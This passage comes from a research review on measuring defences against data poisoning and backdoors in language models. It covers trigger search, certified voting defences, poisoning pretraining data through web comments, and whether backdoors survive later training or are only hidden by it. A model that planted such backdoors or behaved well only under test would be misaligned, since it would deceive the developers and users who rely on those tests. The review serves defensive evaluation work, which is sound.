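| Three baseline search methods | 0.105 to 0.131 | 0.030 to 0.056 |
| Best run of a gradient-based search | 0.167 | 0.987 |

These figures come from an entrant's account in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026). The random sentences score above zero because short phrases overlap by chance. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), also by entrants and possibly about the same entry, likewise reports best similarity scores of around 0.16, comparable to random sampling.

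The best search found inputs that made the model produce the target almost every time, but these inputs were hardly closer to the planted triggers than random sentences were. Someone who knows the exact target text can search for any input that produces it, and such inputs probably exist for clean models too. A REASR of 0.987 is therefore weak evidence that anyone poisoned the model, unless the same search does much worse on a clean one.

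This is consistent with the success of trigger inversion in TrojAI, where a detector only has to decide whether a model has a backdoor. It can do that without finding the exact trigger if inputs that act like triggers are easier to find in poisoned models than in clean ones.

### Ranking 24,000 candidates

Hughes and colleagues made the roughly 800 backdoored models in *ToxScreen* by fine-tuning six openly available models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender has only a model's weights and a behaviour to look for. The attacks aim to make the model answer harmful requests, label them as safe, write in a very negative tone, or speak badly of one public figure. The triggers range from a single short word to a style of slang.

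Their simplest tool is a token look-up. They take about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, add the planted trigger to the list, insert each candidate into about 150 test prompts, and rank the candidates by attack success rate. The test requires about 3.6 million answers for each model and attack.

The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. By chance it would rank first about once in 24,000 attempts, so the ranking clearly does better than chance. Three gradient-based search methods never found the trigger. They instead produced generic strings that made the model misbehave, much as the best entries in the Trojan Detection Challenge did.

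Hughes and colleagues conclude that the look-up recovers the trigger "wherever the backdoor is effective", but not all of their backdoors were effective. The table gives the ASR, in percent, of the strongest backdoor for each goal and model when the trigger was present.

| Attacker's goal | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer harmful requests | 38 | 22 | 64 | 82 | 79 | 40 |
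| Label harmful requests as safe | 100 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 70 | 96 |
| Write in a negative tone | 83 | 85 | 5 | 71 | 75 | 8 |
| Speak badly of one person | 95 | 63 | 92 | 97 | 55 | 100 |

In six of the 24 cases, even the strongest backdoor worked less than half of the time. Missing a backdoor this weak shouldn't count against the look-up, but a defender can't know in advance whether a model's backdoor is weak or strong.

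The look-up also performed poorly on some backdoors that worked. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the strongest safe-label attack succeeded 100% of the time, but the planted trigger ranked 23rd in the look-up because other candidates scored higher. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random candidates also flipped the label. Without any added word, the strongest attack on that model flipped the label only 1% of the time. If these figures describe the same version of the model, it had learned to respond to almost any added word, so the trigger's first-place rank meant little.

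### Ranking is easier than searching

The planted trigger was always on the candidate list, so the look-up measures how well a defender can recognise the trigger rather than find it. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a random draw of 24,000 would include a one-token trigger only 24% of the time. Testing the whole vocabulary would take 15 million answers, a large but feasible number. It would also produce about four times as many false leads, so a trigger with two candidates above it on the shorter list would probably have about eight above it on the full one.

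Longer triggers are much harder to find. That vocabulary has 10 billion ordered pairs of tokens, so testing them all on 150 prompts would take 1.5 trillion answers. Several triggers in *ToxScreen* are phrases or names longer than one token, so the defender could test them only because the researchers had put them on the list. The researchers also inserted each candidate at the position used in training, which a real defender would have to guess.

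The defender gets even more help with the attack on one public figure. The judge that scores the candidates is told which person to check for, and that person is the trigger, so the defender knows the trigger from the start.

The amount of poison probably helped too, because for most of the models 10% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. With 1,000 clean examples, 10% means 111 poisoned ones and 1% means ten. Hughes and colleagues trained some models at 1% and 5%, but they report the look-up results by model, goal and trigger, not by the amount of poison. The 14 first places are therefore weak evidence about an attacker who can plant only a few examples. Some of TrojAI's language-model detectors failed on weaker backdoors, which is a reason to expect a lower score against such an attacker.

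Requiring a tool to recover the exact trigger can also understate what a defender has found. One backdoor used several names for Joe Biden as its trigger, but the 8-billion-parameter model also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with an ASR of up to 97%. A defender who found "Barack Obama" would have good reason to reject the model, but a strict comparison with the planted trigger would count that finding as a failure.

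### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

Many random strings can make a weakly protected model misbehave. On the 8-billion-parameter model, half of the candidates that were not the trigger had an ASR of 53% or more in the attack on refusals. To separate these from planted triggers, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the model's refusal, or whichever behaviour they were studying, depends on the input and the weights together. They write this strength as $\sigma_1$ and compare its value with the candidate $c$ inserted to its value without it:

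$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

A low ratio suggests that the candidate bypasses the refusal mechanism. When the researchers kept only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80, they removed most false leads and kept nearly all planted triggers. But their description of the method sets the limit at 0.70, so they may have chosen 0.80 after seeing the results. A fairer test would fix the limit before applying it to new models.

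They also suggest watching for unusual scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. Poisoned models' scores differed from those of their matched clean controls by up to 10 percentage points. Attacks on refusals lowered the score, and attacks on tone raised it. But the defender in their threat model couldn't measure that difference without a matched clean control, which the defender doesn't have.

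Hughes and colleagues consider a model suspicious if almost any string can jailbreak it. That vulnerability is a good reason for a company not to deploy the model, but it is weak evidence of poisoning. In Li and colleagues' tests, the unpoisoned Mistral-7B complied with 83% of harmful requests.

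## Testing against adaptive attackers, worst cases and proofs

A test with a fixed set of attacks can show that a defence fails, but it can't show that the defence is safe, because the next attacker may know how it works. Suppose a benchmark runs a set $A$ of attacks against a defence. Then

$$\max_{a \in A} \mathrm{ASR}(a) \;\le\; \max_{\text{any } a} \mathrm{ASR}(a)$$

The highest attack success rate (ASR) in a benchmark is a lower bound on the highest rate that any attacker within the same threat model could reach. If the best of 20 attacks succeeds 5% of the time, the true maximum could be 6% or 95%. *DistillGuard* (2026), an evaluation of defences against people who copy a model by training on its answers, tried only a naive attacker, so it describes its figures as upper bounds on the protection.

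### Poison prepared with the filter in mind

The early evidence for poisoning comes from *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). They trained linear classifiers to recognise spam emails and to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The defender used one of five filters, each of which removed the 5% of each class that looked most unusual by its own rule, such as a high training loss. The attacker could add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data, about 124 emails or 750 reviews.

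None of the older attacks that the researchers tried got past the filters, so a benchmark made up of those attacks would have rated the filters as excellent. The researchers then prepared new poison that took the filters' rules into account. With the filters running, the error rate rose from 3% to 24% on the emails and from 12% to 29% on the reviews. They counted an attack as successful only if it did serious damage against all five filters, so the attacker didn't need to know which one the defender had chosen.

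The attacker in this experiment knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure, more than most outsiders would know. The poison consisted of word counts that need not match any sentence a person could write, so a human reader might have noticed it. The size of the effect may therefore not carry over to language models.

### What an adaptive test requires

Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that defences should be tested against attackers who adapt their strategy to the particular defence and put considerable resources into beating it. Using such attackers, they got past 12 published defences against malicious prompts, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero.

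In an adaptive poisoning test, the altered poison must also still work after training, because an attacker gains nothing by getting harmless poison past a filter. Researchers should therefore use the same altered poison to measure both the filter's recall and the attack success rate (ASR) after retraining.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) proposes a filter for the training data of text-summarising models and an audit of the finished model, and tests both against adaptive poison. With 10% of the data poisoned, the filter caught an average of 90.4% of the poisoned examples across nine models and six datasets. This fell to 73.8% when the poison no longer stood out on the measure the filter uses. The filter would then miss 262 of every 1,000 poisoned examples, up from 96.

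The audit still flagged every poisoned model, though its average score of 8.1 was not far above the threshold of 7.5. The researchers conclude that when an attack weakens one defence, the other can still detect it. This is true of the strategies they report, but most of those target one defence at a time, and an attacker who knew about both would try to beat both. The same people designed the defences and the attacks, so they had less reason than an outsider to keep trying after an attack failed.

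In the oracle tests by Draganov and colleagues, the defender, not the attacker, adapted, so the filters' failure there is much stronger evidence than a filter's success against an attacker who didn't adapt.

### The tester's effort

The main objection to adaptive tests is that they are hard to standardise. A leaderboard lets readers compare defences because they all face the same attacks. Testers build each adaptive attack for one defence, and they often differ in skill and patience, so a low score can mean that the defence is strong or that the tester gave up early.

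The time a tester gives an attack can change the result. Koh and colleagues published timings for two attacks that each raised the error on the email data to 17%, one in 27 seconds and the other in 286 minutes. A tester who had only the slower attack and stopped it after an hour would have reported a lower error, making the filters look better than they were.

*Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) tests a filter for documents that a chatbot retrieves. Adaptive attacks against the filter succeeded 22% of the time on average and 35% at most. The researchers argue that the attacks' long running times make them less of a threat. But an attacker who needs only one success can wait for days. Testers with many settings to cover usually can't run each attack that long, so the 35% probably still underestimates what a patient attacker could do.

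Adaptive testing takes more computation for attacks on training data, because each attempt requires training a new victim model. At 30 minutes per run, as in *PoisonForge*, 100 attempts against one defence would take 50 hours on one graphics processor. Few testers would have the computing resources to pre-train a model from scratch 100 times.

A benchmark could keep its fixed attacks for comparing defences and add an adaptive test with stated limits on the attacker's knowledge, attempts and computing time. If testers also published the highest ASR so far after each attempt, readers could see whether it was still rising when the attacker reached a limit. Testers should then rerun the most successful attack with new random seeds, because the best result from many attempts is partly due to luck.

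### Easy and hard targets

Even with a fixed attack and defence, the score depends heavily on which targets are chosen, as with the aeroplane images that Xu and colleagues attacked. They argue that researchers measuring an attack's strength should report its results on the hardest targets, and they propose ways to find those targets without running any attack.

Their main measure is ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA). They train many clean models from different random starting points, and after each pass through the data they check whether the model gives the target image its correct label:

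$$\text{EPA} = \frac{\text{number of correct checks}}{\text{models} \times \text{passes}}$$

With 100 models and 40 passes, each image gets 4,000 checks, and an image classified correctly in 3,600 of them has an EPA of 0.9. The idea is that an image whose predicted label keeps changing during clean training needs only a small push to end up with the wrong one. When the true label is unknown, the dominant prediction score replaces EPA. It counts how often the models gave the most common label.

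Xu and colleagues took the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and ran 72,000 attacks on them. For aeroplanes, the average ASR was 47.3% on the high-EPA images and 93.8% on the low-EPA ones. For dogs, they also varied the budget:

| Altered images out of 50,000 | ASR on high-EPA dogs | ASR on low-EPA dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.1%) | 26.3% | 66.2% |
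| 125 (0.25%) | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| 250 (0.5%) | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| 500 (1%) | 96.3% | 98.8% |

The groups barely differ at the customary budget of 1%, so a benchmark that tests only that budget would miss the difference between them. In another test, altering 50 training images worked 70.0% of the time on the ten easiest target images, and altering 2,500 worked 72.5% of the time on the ten hardest.

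EPA is much less informative about ordinary images than these extremes suggest. Across 200 randomly chosen images from one class, its correlation with the ASR was −0.144, accounting for only about 2% of the variation. For a second attack, Bullseye Polytope, the correlation was −0.511, accounting for about 26%. In one test on TinyImageNet, the ASR was 65.6% on high-EPA images and 25.0% on low-EPA ones, although high-EPA images should have had the lower ASR. Xu and colleagues attributed this to the models having too few training images per class.

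Some of the successes on easy targets may also have happened without the poison. In 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and wrong label, the clean model already gave the attacker's label. The researchers removed these from a later analysis, but apparently not from the comparison of high and low EPA. These cases can't explain the whole gap between the two groups, because the researchers also ran a transfer-learning test using only images that the clean models classified correctly at the end of training. In that test, Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 49.8% of the high-EPA images and 94.7% of the low-EPA ones.

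Two further measures take account of which wrong label the attacker wants. The poisoning distance $\delta$ is the smallest single training step towards the wrong label $y_p$ that makes a clean model $f$ with weights $w_c$ give the target image $x_t$ that label:

$$\delta = \min\{\eta > 0 : f(x_t;\, w_c - \eta\, g) = y_p\}$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the model's error when $y_p$ is treated as the right answer. The budget measure $\tau$ estimates the smallest share of poisoned training data that could bring the model to the weights this step produces. For aeroplanes, the hardest wrong label to induce had an average $\tau$ of 0.237%, or about 120 images, and an ASR of 57%. The easiest had a $\tau$ of 0.190%, or 95 images, and an ASR of 74%. Each measure ranked the hardest and easiest labels correctly in eight of the ten classes.

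The quantity $\tau$, which Xu and colleagues call a lower bound, applies to one particular set of weights. It isn't a certificate, because an attacker might produce the same mistake with different weights and less poison.

### When the easiest targets matter

The hardest targets are the right test of a claim that an attack is powerful because they are the attacker's worst case, but the defender's worst case is the easiest targets. Suppose that, with a defence in place, an attack succeeds 2% of the time on 95 images and 90% of the time on the other five. The average, 6.4%, is a fair estimate of the risk if the attacker wants one particular image, chosen without regard to its difficulty. If any of the 100 would do, the attacker picks an easy one and succeeds 90% of the time. A benchmark that used only the hardest images would give a success rate of 2% and make the defence look very effective.

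Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that defenders give extra protection to the low-EPA inputs, for example through manual inspection. This is feasible when the inputs to protect are known, as with the faces of a company's staff, but much less so for a chatbot, whose developer can't list the requests in advance.

### A proof by voting

A certificate doesn't depend on the tester's skill or choice of attacks. The best-known method for neural networks is partition-and-vote training, which *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced for image classifiers. With 50 models, it works as follows.

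1. The developer sorts the training examples into 50 groups with a fixed rule that looks only at the example itself. Adding an example therefore can't move any other example to a different group.
2. The developer trains one model on each group and fixes the random choices in advance, so that the same group always produces the same model.
3. All 50 models vote on each new input. Suppose 35 vote for "stop sign", 10 for "speed limit" and 5 for something else.
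4. A poisoned example lands in one group, so it can affect only one model. At worst it turns a vote for "stop sign" into a vote for "speed limit", which narrows the gap by two.

After 12 poisoned examples, the vote is at worst 23 to 22 and the answer is still "stop sign". A thirteenth could make it 22 to 23. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, the certified size is

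$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor = \left\lfloor \frac{35 - 10}{2} \right\rfloor = 12$$

If the runner-up would win a tie, the gap counts as one smaller, which makes no difference here.

The proof assumes that a single example can take over a whole model, so within the limit of 12 it holds whatever the attacker knows and however long they work. If the developer's data is already poisoned with at most 12 added examples, the clean data would have given the same answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that such certificates cover backdoors as well as triggerless attacks, provided that the trigger doesn't fool models trained on clean data.

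The 12 refers to examples added or deleted. Altering an existing example counts as one deletion and one addition, so the certificate covers only six altered examples. The certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong. Levine and Feizi therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs whose answers are both correct and certified at a given attack size.

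### What the guarantee costs

A certificate can't exceed half the number of models, so a larger certificate requires more models, each trained on less data. In the table, the median certified size is the attack size at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Dataset | Models | Training images per model | Median certified size | Accuracy without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 50 | 448 | 95.9% |
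| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 20 | 509 | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | about 780 | 20 | 89.2% |
| Traffic signs | 100 | about 390 | 4 | 55.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 5 | 55.7% |

A model can learn to read digits from 20 examples, but not to recognise the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 reduced both the accuracy and the certified size, because the models became so inaccurate that their votes were spread across the classes. A standard classifier in the 2021 benchmark reached 95% accuracy on these images, so the guarantee against nine additions or deletions lowers accuracy by roughly 25 percentage points, although the networks differ.

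Certificates are much larger under a weaker threat model, in which the attacker can change labels but not images, because every model can then learn from all the images and needs labels only for its own group. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified a median of 392 changed labels with 89.0% accuracy. These certificates do not cover an attacker who can add images.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) enlarges the certificates by using each example to train several models. Better voting schemes may not add much more. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, partition-and-vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as its models learn from as few examples as possible. That factor could still be large in practice, but the conjecture suggests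 that researchers should work on models that need less data.

### Certificates for language models

A language model writes one token after another, so changing an early token can change everything after it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore separates two guarantees: stability, which means the attacker can't change the output at all, and validity, which means the attacker can't make the model produce a specified harmful output.

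Validity is easier to certify. In the vote of 35 to 10, 13 poisoned examples might be enough to change the answer. But if the attacker wants an answer that got no votes, 17 poisoned examples would still leave that answer behind, 18 to 17 at best, so the certificate for it is 17.

Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 copies of a model with about a billion parameters to choose the right software tool for a request. They divided 50,000 examples among the copies, 100 each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the system call a different tool, which is almost the maximum for 500 models. Accuracy rose from 40% before fine-tuning to 67%, but a developer would also want to know the accuracy of a single model trained on all 50,000 examples. An answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model, though running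 the models in parallel would cut the delay. Retraining only the last three layers of each model was about six times faster, but it lowered the median guarantee to 163 examples and accuracy to 54%.

The certificates were far weaker for preference training, where the researchers used only 20 models. With one changed example, the guaranteed part of an answer averaged about six tokens. With nine changed examples, it averaged half a token or less. A different voting procedure raised this only to about one token.

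Ghitu and Wicker also calculate a collective certificate, which limits how many of 100 prompts one poisoned dataset can affect. With nine changed examples, it raised the share of prompts protected against a harmful first token from 55% to 99% on one model. The certificate doesn't help against an attacker who cares about only one prompt. The gain may also be overstated. As printed, the calculation assumes the attacker can't influence models that aren't already voting for the harmful token, which are the models an attacker would need to change. This could be a misprint, but the collective certificate for stability improved the same model's result by less than one point.

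Voting also helped against an attack far too large for any proof to cover. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data with the attack from *PoisonBench*, while a proof for a vote among 20 models can cover at most ten changed examples. The attack succeeded less often against the ensemble than against a single model in all 24 comparisons, and in one case its success rate fell from 48.9% to 5.7%. But the attack was not designed to beat a vote, so these figures are again upper bounds on the protection.

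### Finding the exact worst case

Partition-and-vote certificates are sound, meaning they never overstate protection, but incomplete, meaning they can understate it. One poisoned example rarely takes over a whole model, so the answer in the 35-to-10 case might survive 40 poisoned examples even though no one could prove it.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) finds the true worst case for ordinary training without a vote. It writes the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as a single optimisation problem. While the solver runs, it keeps the most damaging attack found so far and a proven limit on the damage any attack could do. When that attack's damage equals the limit, the result is exact.

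So far this works only for tiny problems. The models were linear, and the datasets had 80, 100 and 320 training examples. On the 100-example dataset, the solver proved the worst case within its one-hour limit only for attacks that changed fewer than six labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100 and about 1.2 billion ways to choose six. With 1,000 examples, a typical size for a fine-tuning experiment, there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose ten labels.

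The guarantee also applies only to one random starting point and one order of the data, so a developer who retrains with a different seed would need a new proof. The method's most immediate use is probably to check other tests. On a small problem, researchers could compare their adaptive attack with the true worst case to see how much the attack missed.

### Certified sizes and realistic budgets

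The certified sizes can be compared only roughly with the attack budgets that worked in experiments, because the attacks and victim models differ.

| Setting | Median certified size | Budgets that worked in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50 models | 9 additions or deletions, or 4 altered images | 50 altered images against easy targets |
| Tool-calling model, 500 models | 249 changed examples | 10 in *PoisonForge*, 50–90 for GPT-3.5-turbo, at least 750 in *SilentCall* |
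| Preference data, 20 models | 3–8 changed examples, for the first token only | About 4,800 pairs in *PoisonBench* |

The CIFAR-10 certificate is more than ten times too small for the attacks it would need to cover. The tool-calling certificate is large enough for many fine-tuning attacks, though not for the one in *SilentCall*. It also covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 voting models start from the same pre-trained model, so a backdoor in that model would be present in all of them.

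Extending the method to pre-training would be very expensive. Certifying a model against the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted would take at least 500 models in perfect agreement. Dividing their largest corpus of 260 billion tokens among 500 models would leave 520 million tokens each, enough for a model with 26 million parameters at their ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Giving each model the full 13 billion parameters would take 130 trillion tokens.

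## Using a score as evidence about a real training pipeline

If a filter catches 90% of the poisoned items in a benchmark, a developer can conclude that its own training pipeline is protected only if three conditions hold. Real attackers must use poison much like the benchmark's, all of it must pass through the filter, and the tenth that the filter misses must do no harm in a model of the developer's size after every later stage of training. The first condition is doubtful because benchmark poison can carry cues from its construction and real attackers can adapt to the filter. The other two depend on the developer's own pipeline, which few benchmarks imitate.

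### From a web page to the training set

Press reports also draw conclusions about real attacks that experiments don't support. Souly and colleagues planted 250 poisoned documents in the training data itself, and they tested neither the largest models nor realistic post-training. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication about the US government, nevertheless wrote that an attacker needs only to post 250 poisoned documents online to put a backdoor in a language model of any size.

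Most of what people post online never reaches a training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that text an outsider adds to someone else's page through a comment section will reach one. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text in open pre-training datasets. They replaced the comments in stored copies with planted text, without posting anything on live sites, and ran the copies through the published steps that produced one open dataset.

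| Step | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and similar features | 28.8% |
| The page passes a filter for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes a quality classifier | 47.1% |

Multiplying the shares gives about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. At 0.13%, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 of them into the training data. Graf and colleagues argue that automated posting makes this feasible. The 0.13% estimate may be too high, because a site can show comments and still block automated posting. The figure could also differ with another developer's filters.

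It is also doubtful that 250 comments would be enough. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain about 9,400 words, while Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens. Anyone who combines the two results assumes that a short comment affects a model as much as a long document.

The poison itself had little effect on filtering. About 7.2% of pages with their original comments passed all the filters, compared with 5.5% of pages with planted comments. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In a separate test, rewriting removed planted gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims. A benchmark that plants gibberish may therefore overstate the danger to a developer who rewrites text.

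### The same recall on a larger corpus

An attacker who can reach a fixed share of the web plants more documents as the corpus grows. If an attack needs about the same number of documents at every size, as Souly and colleagues found, the filter has to improve just to keep the developer equally safe. Let $N$ be the number of documents in the corpus, $\pi$ the poisoned share and $k$ the largest number of poisoned documents that does no harm. The filter then needs a recall of at least

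$$r = 1 - \frac{k}{\pi N}$$

Suppose one document in 100,000 is poisoned and 100 poisoned documents do no harm. A corpus of 100 million documents contains 1,000 poisoned ones, so a filter with 90% recall is enough. A corpus of 10 billion contains 100,000, so the filter needs 99.9% recall. With 90% recall, it would leave 10,000 poisoned documents in the larger corpus.

This problem doesn't arise with an attacker who can plant only a fixed number of documents, such as a supplier with a contract for one dataset. The developer therefore has to decide which kind of attacker it faces before applying the benchmark's recall.

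### Whether planted behaviour survives later training

The fine-tuning and preference training that usually follow pre-training could each weaken a backdoor. Reinforcement learning, a further stage in which the model practises tasks and a program rewards correct results, could also weaken it.

The evidence on whether they do is mixed. The results below come from poisoning 0.1% of the pre-training text, except those of Souly and colleagues, who planted their backdoor while resuming the pre-training of an existing model.

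| Experiment | Largest model | Planted behaviour | After clean later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* | 7 billion parameters | Gibberish, repeating the prompt, biased comparisons, answering harmful requests | The first three persist, and harmful answers do not |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | Running the attacker's command | 92.7% or 10.5%, depending on the trigger |
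| Graf and colleagues | 1.3 billion | Preferring one brand to a rival | The shift falls from 19.0 points to 2.6 |
| Souly and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Switching to German | Almost zero, after training aimed at that behaviour |

Later training seems to remove a behaviour most reliably when the training examples directly contradict it. Safety training consists largely of refusals to harmful requests, which may be why the harmful-answer backdoor in Zhang and colleagues' experiment didn't last. Ordinary post-training has no examples that discourage gibberish after a particular phrase, and the backdoor that produced it lasted even when only 0.001% of the text was poisoned. The brand preference is an exception, because most of it disappeared after Graf and colleagues fine-tuned on general chat and safety data with nothing about the brands.

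A backdoor can also stay hidden until later training. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, attack success was low straight after pre-training because the model hadn't yet learned the conversation format used in the tests. The backdoor emerged once fine-tuning had taught the model that format, and neither preference training nor reinforcement learning removed it. A benchmark that stopped after pre-training would have missed almost all of the backdoor's effect.

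The attack success rate (ASR) measured immediately after poisoning also does not predict how long a backdoor lasts. Souly and colleagues planted the German backdoor with three mixtures of poisoned and clean data. All three reached an ASR of almost 100%, then faded at different speeds as pre-training continued on clean text. One backdoor's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 further steps.

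Experiments also disagree about the effect of model size. Hu and colleagues' attack became stronger with both triggers as model size increased from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning left about 40% of the brand preference in the smallest model (65 million parameters) but only 14% in the largest. Zhang and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable to the prompt-repeating attack but saw no clear pattern for the other attacks.

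These experiments differ in several ways at once. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor, while Graf and colleagues used poison with no trigger, which clean data may counteract more directly. Graf and colleagues also gave larger models proportionally more text, whereas Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens. Hu and colleagues expect the danger to be at least as great in the largest commercial models. That worry is reasonable, but they are extrapolating from three small model sizes. They also note that commercial developers often add a middle phase of training on high-quality data, and nobody has measured how that phase affects poison.

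Variation between training runs is a further reason for caution. Hu and colleagues' 10.5% success rate for the weaker trigger is a mean over three seeds. One seed gave 20.0%, so the other two must have averaged about 6%. Using the 20.0% seed, they cut the poison to 0.01% of the text and then to 0.0005%, which was 2,500 documents. The success rates were 0.8% and 1.4%, on about 1,000 prompts with 32 attempts each. The backdoor was still there, since the model never ran the command without the trigger, but these single-seed results don't show that the smaller amount of poison worked better.

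Poison planted during fine-tuning varies just as much. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that developers can remove many such backdoors with a simple further round of safety training. But in one experiment it describes, on Llama-2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, backdoors with short triggers lost nearly all their effect after the first round, while those with longer triggers kept a high success rate after several. A benchmark with only short triggers would therefore overstate how well safety training removes backdoors.

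All these experiments assume that the later stages are clean, which would be false if an attacker supplied data for several stages. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies an attacker who can poison fine-tuning and then preference training. In the fine-tuning stage, poisoning 2% of the refusal examples gave an ASR above 90%. That was only 90 of the 4,500 refusals, or 0.37% of the 24,500 examples in the dataset.

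Safety training can also hide a backdoor without removing it, so the model behaves well on every test the developer runs. Reese and colleagues warn that this could create a false sense of security. A developer who relies on later training as a defence should therefore take a model with a known backdoor and measure the attack success rate with the trigger present after the final training stage.

### Access controls and source records

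A filter's recall applies only to the data that passes through the filter. Suppose an attacker has planted 250 poisoned items, 200 in web text and 50 in a file from a data supplier, and the developer adds the file after filtering the web text. A filter with 90% recall removes 180 of the 200, so 70 poisoned items remain and the pipeline as a whole has removed only 72% of them.

Source records would help with this, but no benchmark described so far scores them. One basic record is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. If anyone alters the file, its hash almost certainly changes. A developer who records the hash at collection and checks it before training would notice later tampering. The check would also catch web links whose content has changed since a dataset's compilers listed them. It can't reveal poison already in the file when the developer recorded the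 hash.

Graf and colleagues suggest using a text's source to help filter it. Developers could separate comments from a page's main text, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, or compare copies of a page from different dates and look more closely at new comments. These ideas are sensible because they don't depend on what the poison looks like, but the researchers did not measure how much poison each would catch or how much good text each would lose.

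If a developer learns that one supplier's data was poisoned, good records will also show which models trained on it.

Access controls need a different kind of test. A company could ask some of its staff to try to add harmless, marked examples to the training data without permission, and count how many attempts succeed. If 20 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, since at that rate 20 failures in a row would happen about one time in 20. The result would also cover only the methods the staff thought of.

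### Data that promises a better benchmark score

Developers often adopt outside data because it improves their model's score on a well-known benchmark. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* shows how an attacker could exploit this. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on data that raised a benchmark score and also planted a backdoor. They tested each model on three tasks, with five combinations of who controls the data and how the developer uses it. The score rose in all 30 configurations, and the attack success rate on new inputs was between 82% and 100%.

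In some configurations, the benchmark was not poisoned and the attacker supplied only the training data. In others, the benchmark's test questions were poisoned, and the developer trained on them or on rewritten versions. The attack success rate (ASR) was still at least 90% when the developer rewrote the questions and then deleted any rewrites that stayed too close to the originals.

For two of the three tasks, the researchers measured the gain against the model before fine-tuning, so clean data of the same kind might have helped as much, though a developer would see the gain either way. The evidence is also limited because the models had 3 and 4 billion parameters, the researchers ran each configuration once, and the attack success rate reached at most 30% when they poisoned preference data instead. They also didn't test whether a real developer would adopt the data, which presumably depends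 on the supplier's reputation as well as the score.

Developers should treat benchmark data like any other outside data, recording who made it and which version they downloaded, and checking it as they would text from an unknown supplier. Training on test questions inflates the score, and the risk of poisoning is a second reason to keep them out of training. Benchmarks for poisoning call for the same caution, since their designers publish collections of working poisoned examples. A clear label on every file would help other people keep those examples out of their training data.

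### Real attempts and a possible check

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, tried to get AI models to repeat Russian propaganda, according to a study in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that ExecutiveGov cites. In follow-up research, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that popular chatbots cite websites linked to the network. These citations are weak evidence of poisoned training data, because a chatbot that searches the web can cite a page it never trained on.

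TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who want to flood the internet with misleading material, and artists who use a tool called Nightshade to alter their pictures so that models learn the wrong things from them. The article reports no measured effect on any commercial model. The operators of Poison Fountain also want to corrupt models, but the published test of their output measured only how much of it passes through filters.

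None of these cases lets anyone check a benchmark's prediction. A check would need the number of poisoned items that reached a particular model's training data, a planted behaviour precise enough to score, a baseline without the poison, and a prediction recorded beforehand. The attacker knows what they posted and the developer knows what the filters kept, but outsiders usually know neither.

Zhang and colleagues, following a suggestion from earlier researchers, propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs at several poison budgets, then measure how well the backdoors work at the end of the pipeline.

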